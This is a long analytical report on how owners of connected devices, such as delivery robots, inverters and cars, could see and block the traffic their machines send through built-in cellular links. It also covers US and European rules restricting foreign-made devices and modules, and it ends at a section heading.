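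Whether the owner should also be able to block the traffic depends on what happens when the device stops communicating. If it does, a manufacturer can refuse a warranty claim, a lender can send somebody to look at the car, and Nvidia can inspect a data centre, so none of them needs a link that the owner can't switch off. An emergency call is different, because making it later can't help a driver who has already died. The same applies to a fix for faulty brakes if other people could be hurt before anyone persuades the owner to install it.

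## Which designs would let the owner see and block again?

A manufacturer could let the owner see and block the traffic on a device's own connection while keeping most of that connection's legitimate uses. Engineers know several ways to do this, ranging from little more than a different SIM contract to a product redesign.

Suppose a catering company owns 20 delivery robots. In the depot, they charge and use the company's Wi-Fi. On the street, each robot uses a built-in modem, and the manufacturer holds the SIM contract. A robot spends ten hours a day on the street and sends a 500-byte status report every second, or 18 megabytes a day. When it gets stuck, it sends video at 1 megabit per second to one of the manufacturer's staff, who steers it free. Twelve minutes of video a day adds 90 megabytes. The company can log what the robots send in the depot, but it sees none of the 108 megabytes that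 each robot sends from the street every day.

### Leaving the modem out, or letting the owner switch it off

The simplest solution is a version of the product without a modem, such as the cheapest model of Unitree's robot dog. A manufacturer can also include a modem but no way to install software through it. The VDL bus that Ruter tested could not receive updates remotely, and it still carried passengers. A delivery robot without a modem could work in a hospital with good Wi-Fi, but not on the street.

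With a removable modem, the same product can serve customers who want it to have its own network connection and customers who don't. Many industrial computers already take their modem as a plug-in card. An owner who pulls out the card can see the empty socket, which is much better evidence that the modem is disconnected than a setting on a screen.

A physical switch is more convenient, but it has to cut the modem's power. If it only signals the robot's software to stop transmitting, the owner still has to trust the software. Purism's Librem 5 phone has a switch that disconnects power from the modem, so the design is practical even in a small device.

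A switch that turns off the modem can shorten the time when traffic is hidden from the owner, though she still can't see any while the modem is on. NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the British cyber security agency wrote with partners in six other countries, recommends enabling connections only when somebody needs them. If the caterer's staff switched off the modems in the depot, the robots would have an unmonitored link for ten hours a day instead of 24, and the robots could still download updates over Wi-Fi.

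A robot can't call for help while its modem is switched off. A thief could also use the switch, so it should be behind a locked cover.

### An eSIM that the owner controls

An owner who wants to keep the mobile connection can try to take over the subscription. If the device has a SIM slot and accepts any card, she can insert her own. If it has an eSIM, she needs control of the soldered chip that holds the subscription.

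GSMA's *eSIM IoT Architecture and Requirements* (2026) sets out how this works for machines without a screen or keyboard. GSMA's *SGP.32 v1.3* (2026), published in May, is the detailed technical standard. The chip stores one or more profiles, each doing the job of a SIM card. A server called the remote manager controls which profile the chip uses.

To move a robot to its own subscription, the caterer would first buy one from a mobile operator, which prepares a profile on a download server. The remote manager sends the robot an activation code. A program on the robot uses the code to fetch the profile and passes it to the chip. The manager then signs a command to enable the profile. The chip checks the signature, switches to the new profile and returns a signed result. If the robot can't reach the manager through the new profile, the chip can switch back to the old one. The manager can disable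 or delete a profile with similar signed commands.

GSMA lists device owners, mobile operators and service providers among the parties who should be able to do all this remotely, but it doesn't decide which of them will. A chip with no manager accepts the first one the robot's software offers. After that, it normally accepts another only if an existing manager signs the change. The chip's maker or the robot's manufacturer can install a manager in the factory. The caterer then needs that manager to sign a single command adding the caterer's own, but the standard doesn't require the manufacturer to send it. Chips may also offer a reset that removes all managers, but they don't have to.

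After a handover, the caterer should remove the manufacturer's manager, because a chip can accept commands from several managers at once. It should also look for a fallback profile, which the robot's software can activate when it registers the normal connection as failed. If the caterer blocked the manufacturer's servers and the software treated this as a failure, the robot might go back to the manufacturer's subscription. Some chips can also download and enable a profile from a preset server without a manager's signature, but the caterer's manager can change that setting.

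The standard includes an optional emergency profile for devices that can make voice calls, which allows only calls to an emergency centre and calls back from it. A car with this profile could keep emergency calling while its owner disabled the ordinary subscription. That would remove the carmakers' best argument against an off switch.

The owner still depends on the device's software, which carries the manager's commands to the chip. GSMA's list of risks includes malicious software that blocks every command. But the software shouldn't be able to forge the chip's signed confirmation, so the caterer would at least notice that no confirmation had arrived.

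Companies have only recently begun to use SGP.32. RCR Wireless' *How the new SGP.32 eSIM standard will transform IoT connectivity* describes the first commercial deployment by the Dutch operator KPN, with the equipment-tracking company Trackunit. IDEMIA, which sells certified eSIMs, says over 20 companies have selected its product for commercial use. IoT Now's *floLIVE launches full support for SGP.32 eSIM standard* (2026) forecast that broad adoption would build during 2026, after limited trials.

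Sellers promote the standard as a way to avoid dependence on one supplier. A robot manufacturer that runs its own remote manager gets that freedom immediately, but the robot's buyer gets it only if the manufacturer hands over control.

### Bringing the mobile traffic to the owner's gateway

If the caterer had its own subscription, it could suspend a robot's service and see how much data the robot used, but the traffic would still go straight from the operator to the internet. The caterer would need a private APN to inspect that traffic.

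One design sends the robot's traffic through the caterer's firewall when the robot is on the street, much as happens on the depot's Wi-Fi. The caterer can then record where the traffic goes and how much there is, and block any packets it doesn't want.

The caterer couldn't read the robots' messages but could still learn from how much data they sent. If a robot sent video during all ten hours on the street, it would upload 4.5 gigabytes, more than 40 times the expected 108 megabytes. The caterer would see this in the firewall's records on the first day.

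An operator can also filter the traffic, but less flexibly. TELUS's *Connectivity Options (Internet & VPN)*, the Canadian operator's documentation, says customers can restrict a private APN to approved internet destinations only by IP address, not by domain name. Cloud servers often change addresses, so such a list could soon block a legitimate server or permit one that now belongs to somebody else. A caterer that routes all the traffic through its own gateway can write rules using domain names.

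The caterer has to pay for the private APN and keep the gateway running. If the gateway fails, all 20 robots lose their connection at once. Routing traffic through the gateway also adds delay, which matters when somebody is steering a robot by video. A company with a fleet can manage this, but few households would set up a private APN for a lawnmower.

### When a private APN lets intruders in

Customers may trust a private APN too much because it is called "private". In December 2025, attackers shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a Polish heat and power plant that serves 50,000 residents. Operators reacted quickly enough to keep the heat on. An investigation of more than three months found that the attackers had reached the plant's control network through a private APN, according to the *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) by CERT Polska,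 the Polish incident-response team. CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack of its kind.

A faulty configuration let any device on the private APN communicate with any other. CERT Polska surveyed organisations with similar systems and found the same fault was common in Poland, and it believes this is also true in other countries. On such a network, an intruder who took over one delivery robot could try to reach the other 19, and perhaps the caterer's computers too.

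Street robots are also easy to pick up, which makes them good targets for the physical attacks that Rapid7's researchers demonstrated. None of the cellular devices they examined had protection against tampering, and most did not encrypt sensitive data before passing it to the module. Anyone who opens such a device could read the unencrypted data, even if the device uses a private network.

A private APN can still be useful, but these findings mean that the caterer should treat it like the public internet. The caterer should have the operator block traffic between robots, and should end the tunnel in a separate network zone, with a firewall between that zone and the office network. Rapid7 also recommends encrypting data before it reaches the module.

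### One controlled exit inside the device

A manufacturer can also build the checkpoint into the machine. Ruter's firewall for its buses uses this approach. In the delivery robot, a small gateway computer would sit between the two radios and the rest of the robot, so all traffic would pass through it whichever radio the robot was using.

When an update arrived, the gateway would store it and check the manufacturer's signature. The caterer could then install the update on one robot, run that robot in the depot yard for a day and release the update to the other 19 if nothing went wrong. This would work even if the caterer couldn't read the update.

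The same gateway could check commands. NCSC recommends checking each message, including any values encoded inside it, against a description of valid messages. The robot's gateway might accept "stop" and "go to", but reject any speed above 6 kilometres an hour. This requires the gateway to read the commands. If the manufacturer encrypts them all the way to the motor controller, the gateway can only delay, count or drop them.

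NCSC advises that manufacturer staff who need access to the robot connect through an intermediary system, which relays the session to the robot and records it. The company can then see who connected and end the session.

NCSC also describes data diodes, which physically allow data to travel in only one direction. A large battery behind a diode could report its temperature to the manufacturer but never receive a command. A diode would not work for the delivery robot, which needs to receive instructions. Even a device that only sends reports could not use ordinary TLS through a diode, because the two ends have to exchange messages to agree on keys.

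Each robot would need an extra computer, and somebody would have to maintain it. Holding back updates also leaves known flaws unfixed for longer. The NCSC uses the term "self-established obsolescence" for devices that remain vulnerable because their operator chose not to update them.

The owner also has to control the gateway, because it helps very little if the manufacturer can reprogram it over the connection it is supposed to guard.

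### A list of permitted destinations

A firewall is easier to configure if the manufacturer says which servers the device needs. *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (Lear, Droms and Romascanu, 2019), also known as RFC 8520 or MUD, defines a standard file for listing them.

When the robot joins the depot's Wi-Fi, it announces a web address. A program on the company's network downloads the file from that address, checks its signature and turns it into rules for the switch or router. For this robot, the file might permit connections only to the servers for fleet control, maps, updates and time. Lear and colleagues give the example of a printer that accepts print jobs from anyone but lets only local computers reach its settings page.

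The manufacturer's entries are "not directives, but suggestions", so the caterer can remove a server it doesn't trust and require its own approval when the manufacturer changes the file.

This approach suits devices with a narrow purpose. Lear and colleagues exclude general-purpose computers and devices that communicate with a very wide range of destinations. If people connect from their homes to help stuck robots, the permitted list might have to be so broad that it offered little protection. Routing their sessions through one named server would solve this.

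Lear and colleagues designed the file mainly to protect devices from attackers, so it doesn't stop a manufacturer from listing its own telemetry server. The owner would still have a signed statement of which connections the manufacturer considers necessary. If the robot then tried to contact an advertising company, she could point to the file and ask why.

A device may also announce the wrong address to get more access than it should have. A certificate installed in the factory makes this harder.

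On the mobile link, the robot can't announce the file's address as it does on Wi-Fi. The standard allows other methods, so the caterer's software could use the robot's serial number to look up the file and apply its rules at the private APN's gateway. The file can identify cloud servers by name, so a filter that accepts only numeric addresses, such as TELUS's, couldn't apply those rules directly.

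NIST published a demonstration of the standard for homes and small businesses in 2021, so the technology works, but few manufacturers seem to publish the files. An owner can write her own list from recorded traffic, but she won't know whether a rare connection is suspicious or an annual certificate renewal.

### Encryption that the owner can audit

None of these methods reliably lets the owner read what the robot sends. *Trust but Verify* (Wilson, Wahby and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way for her to read the messages without being able to alter them or impersonate the robot.

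A TLS connection protects messages with temporary keys that only the two ends know. Wilson and colleagues have the device hand over those keys after both ends have stopped using them. They call the system TLS-Rotate and Release. For the delivery robot, it would work as follows:

1. A small computer on the caterer's network, called an auditor, records the robot's encrypted traffic without being able to read it.
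2. The caterer logs in to the manufacturer's website and requests an audit.
3. The robot and the server switch to new keys.
4. The robot waits for authenticated confirmation that the server no longer accepts the old keys.
5. The robot signs and releases a message with the old keys and two hashes, which are short fingerprints of everything that each side sent under those keys.
6. The auditor compares the hashes with its recording and decrypts the traffic.

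The released message contains the time period, the old key for that period, and separate hashes of the robot's records and the server's records. Changing one recorded byte would change a hash, so nobody could later add a forged message to falsely implicate the robot.

The wait in step 4 prevents an attack. If the robot released the keys as soon as it closed the connection, an attacker could stop the closing message from reaching the server, then use the keys to impersonate the robot and continue the session.

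With Wilson and colleagues' method, the auditor decrypts the same traffic that the robot sends to the server. Having the robot send the owner a separate, readable copy of each message would be simpler, but a dishonest manufacturer could program it to send her harmless copies while sending the server something else.

Wilson and colleagues also argue that a device couldn't release a false key that turned the recording into a different, innocent-looking message, but that argument now looks too strong. In 2018, Yevgeniy Dodis and colleagues showed that someone who chooses two keys for AES-GCM, a cipher that TLS commonly uses, can build a message that passes the integrity check under both. A manufacturer controls both the robot and the server, so it could try this. But the auditor's version would probably contain long stretches of apparently random data, which should make the caterer suspicious.

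Wilson and colleagues' system needs modestly more computing power than ordinary TLS. On a temperature sensor they built from a Raspberry Pi 3, encrypting and sending a gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes) took 11.9 seconds of processor time, about 22 percent more than the 9.8 seconds with ordinary TLS. Changing the keys and preparing the release took less than 2 milliseconds with the quicker of the two methods they timed. They also measured a Nest home camera that uploaded about 200 kilobits per second. At that rate, sending a gibibyte takes almost 12 hours, so the extra work on the same processor would be about two seconds in half a day.

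The system needs no change to the TLS message format, but the server has to support a suitable way of changing keys. In early 2016, the researchers surveyed popular websites that supported long-lived connections and found that 54.2 percent could change keys by reconnecting, while only 12.2 percent supported a lighter method called renegotiation. TLS 1.3, which became a standard in 2018, includes a more efficient way to change keys, so compatibility should be a smaller problem now.

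Wilson and colleagues name no manufacturer that had adopted the system, and it isn't clear whether any has since. They say all the vendors they spoke to were positive, but that is weak evidence of demand because a vendor can praise a prototype without committing to adopt it.

The system can't stop a leak as it happens, because the auditor reads the traffic only afterwards. It also can't expose data that the robot encrypted separately before sending it over TLS. The auditor can decrypt only traffic it has recorded, so the caterer would need the private APN to audit what the robot sends from the street.

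Owners who never run an audit could still benefit from other people's audits. The robot gets no sign of an audit until after it has sent the data, so a manufacturer that cheats risks being exposed by any customer or consumer group that checks. A household could rely on such a group to buy a few lawnmowers and test them.

### A public record of every update

An auditor can show what a robot sent last week, but the next update may change what it sends. A public log of updates would let owners see when the manufacturer releases new software and whether everyone receives the same version.

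Before releasing an update, the manufacturer adds the update's hash to a log that anyone can read. The log combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash covers every entry. If anyone deletes or changes an old entry, the final hash no longer matches. To prove that an update is in a log with a million entries, the operator needs to supply only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The robot can check this proof before installing the update.

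Web browsers have used public logs for years to expose wrongly issued website certificates, and Google publishes one for the system software on its Pixel phones. With Apple's Private Cloud Compute, launched in 2024, an iPhone sends AI requests only to servers whose software appears in a public log. Logging server software matters for robots whose AI runs on remote servers, because a log of the robot's own updates wouldn't reveal a new model on the manufacturer's server.

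A log makes it hard for the manufacturer to secretly send one customer a special update. To change only one caterer's robots, the manufacturer would have to publish the update's hash or get the robots to accept software that wasn't in the log. A dishonest log operator could show the robots one version of the log and everyone else another, so independent witnesses need to compare and sign the log's final hash.

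The caterer can't tell from the hash what an update does. The log also omits changed settings and ordinary commands unless the manufacturer records those too. If the manufacturer's own software checks the log, the manufacturer could remove the check. It would be better to run the check on the gateway inside the robot, provided the caterer controls that gateway.

### The delivery robot with each design

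The table shows what each design would give the caterer while a robot is on the street. The rows for the list of destinations and auditable encryption assume that the caterer also has a private APN, because otherwise it couldn't filter or record the mobile traffic.

| Design | Presence | Destination | Volume | Content | Blocking | Safe offline behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As sold | Only from the manual | No | No | No | No | Unknown |
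| Physical modem switch | The switch shows when the modem has no power | No | No | No | All or nothing | Easy to test |
| Owner's eSIM and private APN | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | By destination | Easy to test |
| Controlled exit inside the robot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if encryption ends there | By destination, and by command if readable | The gateway can trigger a safe stop, if the robot has one |
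| List of permitted destinations | Yes | Yes, with the manufacturer's list for comparison | Yes | No | Automatic for unlisted destinations | No improvement |
| Auditable encryption | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after a delay | By destination | No improvement |
| Public update log | No | No | No | Only which updates exist | Only unlogged updates | No improvement |

The owner's eSIM and private APN would help the caterer most, because they would let it see and block most of the traffic without opening the robot. The caterer would need auditable encryption to check whether the video shows only the moments when a robot was stuck. If it worried more about a bad update, a controlled exit would help more.

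None of these designs makes it safe to cut a robot's connection while it is on the street. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second takes almost five seconds to cross a 7-metre road. If it stops as soon as it loses its connection, it may stop in front of a car. The manufacturer has to program it to finish crossing, move out of the way and wait for somebody to collect it.

NCSC advises organisations to work out what would happen if a link failed, and to have a tested manual procedure. The caterer could block a robot's traffic at the gateway while the robot drives around the yard, then repeat the test with the modem switched off. Both tests are worth running, because the robot may react differently when it has a mobile signal but can't reach its server than when it has no signal.

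### What could still get past the owner

Firmware inside the cellular module is less of a problem once the owner controls the subscription, because the module's own traffic, such as a request to its maker's update server, then has to pass through her gateway too. She should ask the operator to limit the SIM to the private APN so that the module can't connect through a public one.

Text messages are an exception because they travel through the operator's messaging system and never reach the gateway. GSMA requires eSIM chips to support commands for sending texts and for reading the device's location information and serial number. Operators have ordinary uses for these commands, but the commands also let data bypass the owner's firewall. One text carries up to 140 bytes, enough for a location or an instruction to unlock. A 54-kilobyte transcript of an hour-long meeting would need 386 texts,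 which would stand out on a bill. The owner can ask the operator to block texts or list them.

A second, undeclared radio would defeat nearly all of these measures. The robot could send only permitted data over the monitored link and send everything else through the hidden one. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't detect a hidden modem. The NCSC advises buyers to find out about every component, because an undocumented device may change how the product connects. An employee's paired phone could also give the robot a route around the gateway, so the caterer should control which phones can pair with the robot.

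### Manufacturers' objections

Manufacturers could object that an owner who can read the traffic may learn trade secrets. This concern is reasonable for updates, which may contain an AI model that cost millions to train. The manufacturer can encrypt the update file separately, and the owner can still see its size, delay it and check its hash against the log. Secrecy is harder to justify for outgoing data, most of which describes the owner's robot and surroundings. If the manufacturer could add a second layer of encryption to that data, the owner couldn't check what it contains.

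The vendors who spoke to Wilson and colleagues worried about how customers would react to raw data. The owner of a carbon monoxide sensor might panic at a reading of 2 parts per million, although the recommended limit is 9. A short explanation beside the reading would address that worry better than hiding the reading.

An audit can also expose other people. The delivery robot films pedestrians, and the auditor would give the caterer a copy of video that only the manufacturer had before. The caterer should audit a small sample and delete it afterwards. Decrypted traffic may also contain passwords or login codes, which a dishonest auditor could use to pose as the robot. Wilson and colleagues suggest using certificates, which prove the device's identity without sending a reusable secret.

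The safety objection is strongest for urgent fixes, such as one for faulty brakes. The gateway could release these fixes automatically after 48 hours unless the caterer had taken the robot out of service. The caterer could then refuse a fix, but couldn't keep driving the robot among pedestrians on the old software.

The strongest objection is that some owners would protect the controls badly. GSMA warns that an attacker who took over a remote manager could disable the profiles on many devices. A robot manufacturer probably has security staff, while a catering company may have one person handling all its IT. The caterer could pay a mobile operator to run the manager and the gateway. It would then have to trust the operator, but the operator would have less interest than the manufacturer in what the robots record.

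## Do bans on foreign modules and devices restore the owner's control?

Owners can get a robot with a modem switch or an eSIM they control only if a manufacturer chooses to build one. The United States has instead focused mostly on restricting who may make connected devices and their parts.

### How the Covered List works

Companies need the FCC's authorisation before they can import or sell most electronic devices in the United States. Under a 2019 law, the FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security, and it can't authorise new equipment on that list. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the FCC can't add anything to the list on its own. A national security agency must first make a formal determination, which the FCC must then act on.

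At first, the entries named companies. The earliest, from March 2021, cover equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. In December 2025, the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their critical components, the first entry based on where a product was made. It added foreign-made consumer routers in March 2026, and power inverters and "advanced robotic devices" on 28 July.

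These newer entries apply to every foreign country, so a new German robot needs an exemption just as a Chinese one does. The Morrison Foerster law firm's alert *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) describes the ban as neutral on its face but widely understood to target China. A robot counts as American only if its maker builds it in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65 percent of the cost of its components. The threshold rises to 75 percent in 2029.

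### Which robots and inverters count

Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* sets out the definition. An advanced robotic device is a "mechanical mobile device", such as a humanoid, a four-legged robot or an autonomous mobile robot, that meets all of these conditions:

- It is capable of "locomotion, obstacle avoidance, navigation, or movement on the ground".
- It operates at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, in response to commands, sensor data or both.
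- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any ground or docking station.
- It has a sensor that can perceive its environment.
- It has a component that can connect it to a network, by wire or radio, at 200 kilobits per second or more in at least one direction.
- It depends on software, on board or remote, that controls its autonomous navigation or movement, perception, data collection or remote command. Firmware and AI model weights count as software.

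The definition excludes connected vehicles, trains, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial arms. It includes robot vacuums and lawnmowers if they meet the conditions, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

The speed threshold exempts a robot whose only link is NB-IoT, even though NB-IoT is fast enough to carry commands and transcripts. Few robots will qualify for this exemption, because ordinary Wi-Fi and Bluetooth are both faster than the threshold.

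More important for an owner, the definition treats all connections alike. A new foreign robot with only Wi-Fi is barred just like one with a built-in SIM, even though the owner can watch and block the Wi-Fi traffic at her router.

The inverter entry has the same feature. On 20 August, the FCC (2026) narrowed it to inverters that work alongside the public grid, but clarified that it includes wired connections and inverters "designed, equipped, or configured to accept" a communications component. The entry therefore covers an inverter with an empty modem socket, even if its owner never plugs anything in.

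The rule leaves out inverters that can't connect to the grid because the Pentagon considers their risk "limited to local impacts" that people can generally manage on site. But a shutdown might be serious for a remote clinic that runs on solar power. The rule protects the grid, and it protects individual owners only to the extent that their inverters could harm the grid.

### The government's reasons

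The agencies gave two reasons for each listing: dependence on foreign supply, which would be a risk even if every device were secure, and cybersecurity. On cybersecurity, the agencies warned in determinations quoted by the FCC (2026) that foreign firms could "turn off the inverters" and that hostile actors could use robots to watch Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots".

The Department of Energy found no malicious radios in the roughly 30 inverters it examined. This doesn't contradict the case against inverters, which is based on connections that manufacturers openly maintain.

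The agencies also cited three incidents involving robots, which K&L Gates summarises. In early 2026, a vulnerability gave outsiders access to thousands of home robots, including live video, sound and maps of the homes. In September 2025, researchers published an exploit that could spread from one Unitree robot to others nearby. An April 2025 report described a possible pre-installed backdoor in four-legged robots. This was apparently the tunnel service in Unitree's Go1.

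These incidents are evidence that connected robots can be insecure, but weaker evidence that the country of manufacture is the cause. The first two involved security flaws, which an American company could also leave in its products.

### Exemptions and devices already in use

A foreign manufacturer can apply for a "conditional approval", which exempts a device or a class of devices. Only the Pentagon can grant one for robots, but either the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security can grant one for inverters. Approvals can be temporary. For example, Nokia's exemption for one router lasts until 31 October 2027, according to Converge Digest's *FCC Exempts Nokia Wi-Fi 8 Router, Elevon UAS*.

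According to Steptoe, the application a robot maker has to submit by 1 January 2028 covers the company's owners and directors, the origin of every component, who is responsible for software updates, and a dated plan for moving production to the United States. Steptoe lists nothing about whether a buyer can see the robot's traffic or turn off its modem.

The July listings don't affect devices people already own, according to the FCC's fact sheet, and shops can keep importing and selling models that the FCC authorised earlier. The commission has been stricter with the companies it lists by name. On 26 June 2026, it moved to bar imports of their previously authorised models too, according to FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026).

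Under rules from October 2025, a manufacturer could not modify equipment once it was on the list, which would have kept even security fixes from existing robots. The FCC waived this restriction for software and firmware until at least January 2029. The waiver was sensible, because without it known flaws would have stayed open in thousands of homes. But the manufacturer keeps the remote access that worried the agencies, and the owner sees no more of it than before.

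### Components from listed companies

A ban on finished products doesn't stop a company from putting a listed company's chip in a device it sells under its own brand. The FCC has closed this gap in two steps. In October 2025, it barred new devices that contain a modular transmitter (a ready-made radio part, such as a cellular module) from a listed company. The rule took effect on 26 December, according to the Federal Register (2025).

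On 22 July 2026, the FCC extended the ban to "logic-bearing hardware components", defined mainly as parts that use digital techniques and timing signals of more than 9,000 cycles per second (FCC, 2026). Even a cheap processor runs at millions of cycles per second, so almost every digital chip counts. Brackets, resistors, plain battery cells and motors without a controller don't count. A device containing such a component from a listed company is banned if the FCC would have had to refuse the same device made by that company.

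The rule took effect on 13 October. Nine days later, the FCC blocked a wireless video transmitter and a dashboard camera because they contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary, as Smalley (2026) reports in *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*.

The FCC's ban does not cover software or firmware. The FCC cited a lack of support in the comments it received and the difficulty of enforcement, and left the question open. This is a large gap for cellular modules, because their makers continue to influence them mostly through firmware updates.

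The largest gap is that Quectel and Fibocom, the two biggest module makers, were not on the list the FCC published on 28 July. Members of Congress asked the FCC in 2023 to consider adding them, and the FCC passed the request to the security agencies. WireScreen reported in July 2026 that none of those agencies had made the determination needed to add them. The FCC also declined, for now, to ban components from all companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, a ban that would have covered both.

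China Mobile, the third-largest module maker, has a subsidiary on the list, but only for its telephone and data services. The FCC explains that listing a service has no effect on equipment. MeiG, the fourth-largest, isn't on the list. So the component rules did not apply to any of the four largest module makers.

### Quectel and the Pentagon

The Pentagon put Quectel on its own list of "Chinese military companies" in January 2025. Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon has been barred from buying directly from companies on that list, a restriction that ExecutiveGov (2026) calls the "Entity Prohibition". From 30 June 2027, the ban will also cover purchases through contractors. WireScreen notes that, because of an exemption for components, it is unclear how many devices with Quectel modules this extension will affect.

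In a January 2025 press release, Quectel (2025) said it does not work with the military of any country and was "open to full audits". It sued the Pentagon on 11 May 2026. An appeals court has since ruled for another Chinese company on the Pentagon's list, a maker of laser sensors. The court held that the Pentagon must give a company its unclassified reasons and a chance to respond before listing it, according to Morgan Lewis' *Section 1260H Listings Affiliate Past Performance and Best Value Awards* (2026). The procedural ruling may help Quectel, but it doesn't settle whether the company has military ties.

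Quectel's offer of an audit is worth accepting, but an audit couldn't resolve the dispute because auditors could examine the firmware in today's modules but not the firmware Quectel might send next year.

It can also be hard to tell a company's nationality from its product. In December 2024, Quectel licensed its designs and manufacturing technology to Eagle Electronics, a start-up that makes modules in Solon, Ohio. WireScreen objects that the modules are labeled "Made in the USA" although the design is still Quectel's. But the companies also announced that an American firm, Finite State, would compile and audit the firmware. If it does this for every update, a buyer may have more reason to trust that module than an American-designed one that nobody audits.

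### Cars and buses

The Commerce Department published a separate rule for connected vehicles in January 2025. Starting with model year 2027, it bars carmakers from selling cars in the United States that contain connectivity or automated-driving software from companies under Chinese or Russian control or jurisdiction. The ban on connectivity hardware, including cellular modules, starts with model year 2030. A carmaker under such control can't sell connected cars in the United States even if it builds them there.

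This is the broadest restriction on Chinese modules, because it doesn't depend on a list of names. But like the FCC's component rule, it excludes firmware. It also applied only to passenger vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds when the department published it, so it would not have covered an electric bus like the one Ruter tested. The department said it would deal with heavier vehicles separately.

The table shows how each rule would treat a Quectel module in a new product.

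| Rule | What it depends on | Effect on a Quectel module |
|---|---|---|
| Covered List, company entries | The maker's name | None, because Quectel is not listed |
| Covered List, product entries | Where the whole product is made | The module counts only towards the foreign share of the cost |
| FCC component rules | Whether a listed company made the part | None, for the same reason as in the first row |
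| Pentagon ban | The Pentagon's own list | The Pentagon can't buy it from Quectel, with wider limits from June 2027 |
| Connected-vehicle rule | Chinese or Russian control or jurisdiction | Carmakers can't use it from model year 2030 |

An American manufacturer could use a Quectel module and stay far below the 35 percent limit on foreign parts in the second row. A cellular module costs about $9 on average, which is less than 0.2 percent of the component cost of a robot with $5,000 worth of parts.

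### Europe's restrictions

The European Union has mostly left decisions about high-risk suppliers to its member states. In 2020, it recommended restricting these suppliers in sensitive parts of 5G networks, and governments applied the recommendation unevenly. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed binding rules that would remove high-risk suppliers from mobile networks and allow restrictions in other critical sectors.

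A Lithuanian law does more for owners. Since May 2025, it has barred manufacturers from countries Lithuania considers a threat, including China, from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery plants above 100 kilowatts. The plant's owner can keep a Chinese inverter but has to cut off the manufacturer's access. That gives the owner control of the connection when the manufacturer is from one of those countries, but manufacturers from elsewhere can keep their access.

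### Why the producer matters

Supporters of origin rules argue that inspection can't keep up with devices whose software changes after the sale. The FCC notes that antivirus software and firewalls also generally can't detect a backdoor built into a chip, and that such a component may "activate dormant code in the future". If nobody can check every device after every update, the buyer has to trust the producer.

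Whether a ban restores the owner's control depends partly on which government can give the maker orders. A Chinese law requires organisations to assist with intelligence work, and American officials fear that the Chinese government could use it to obtain the access a module maker uses to send updates. Montgomery and Burnham worry that China could disrupt an American military mobilisation during a crisis over Taiwan.

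A government also has more power over companies in its own country when something goes wrong. The FTC could impose a 20-year order on General Motors because GM has its offices, factories and customers in the United States. The agency would have much more trouble enforcing one against a company whose staff and servers are all in Shenzhen.

This argument is strong when applied to equipment that many people depend on at once. One order to one company could switch off thousands of inverters in the same minute, and an owner's firewall doesn't protect her neighbours' inverters. An origin rule can reduce that danger without anyone having to find a backdoor first. The argument is much weaker for a single robot vacuum, which its owner could keep off the internet if it has no modem of its own.

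The argument also justifies a narrower rule than the current one, based on who can send commands and updates. The 65 percent test instead measures where the manufacturer spent its money on parts. Dependence on foreign factories, rather than security concerns about China, explains a ban on robots from Germany or Japan. This is why *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Covered List as a tool of "security-driven industrial policy".

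CCIA (2026), a trade group for technology companies, estimates that the FCC's 2026 actions could cost $5.3 billion over five years, or about $7.7 billion if the FCC adopts its further proposals. CCIA opposes the rules, so its estimate may be high. Robbins (2026), speaking for the robot industry's trade association, AUVSI, told Congress that doing nothing would cost far more. He also called for public investment alongside the restrictions, and American robot makers stand to gain from both.

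### An American robot with a sealed modem

Suppose an American company builds a cleaning robot in Texas from American parts. The robot has a soldered modem, an eSIM that the company controls and no off switch, and it uploads video from its owner's office every night. Because the robot isn't foreign-produced, it can get ordinary FCC authorisation without its maker needing conditional approval. The owner sees as little of its traffic as they would with a Chinese robot.

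The best-documented cases of owners and cities losing control involve American companies. General Motors sold drivers' locations, and Flock reinstalled cameras that cities had told it to remove. Honda and Hyundai, which are from allied countries, passed driving data to a broker. None of the origin rules would have prevented this. By contrast, there is no publicly documented case of a Chinese manufacturer using a built-in connection to shut down American equipment in a crisis.

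The foreign threat could still be real despite that comparison. A government that planned a shutdown would probably save it for a war, so years without a shutdown are weak evidence that one won't happen. But the two kinds of threat need different remedies.

| Threat | What origin rules do | What they leave |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign government orders a mass shutdown | Reduce the number of new devices it could reach | Devices already installed, and older models still on sale |
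| A foreign module maker sends harmful firmware | Keep out modules from companies on the relevant list | Quectel's and Fibocom's modules in most products |
| A manufacturer breaks the law | Make it likelier that an American regulator can act | Violations that nobody can observe |
| A criminal exploits a security flaw | Little, unless American products are more secure | The same flaws in domestic devices |
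| A manufacturer collects or sells the owner's data | Keep some of the data away from foreign companies | Collection by domestic companies |
| A vendor keeps a leased device running | Nothing | The vendor's control of the device |
| The owner can't see or block the traffic | Nothing | The independent connection itself |

The Pentagon could address the problem in the last row with conditional approvals, by refusing to exempt a foreign robot unless the buyer can switch off its modem or send its traffic through her own gateway. That would also reduce the foreign threat, because an order from Beijing can't reach a robot whose owner has blocked the connection. But the robot from Texas needs no exemption, so only a rule for all products would give its owner the same control.

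## What do product certificates check, and what should they check?

There are already rules that apply to products from every country, and most of them lead to an approval, a label or a declaration that the manufacturer signs. The cleaning robot from Texas could lawfully carry several of these despite its sealed modem and nightly video uploads. Five questions can be used to judge how much its owner would learn from them. Must the manufacturer disclose every radio? Can the owner switch each radio off? Does the device work safely offline? Can she or an auditor see what data it sends and where? Does an update trigger a new check?

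### What the FCC measures

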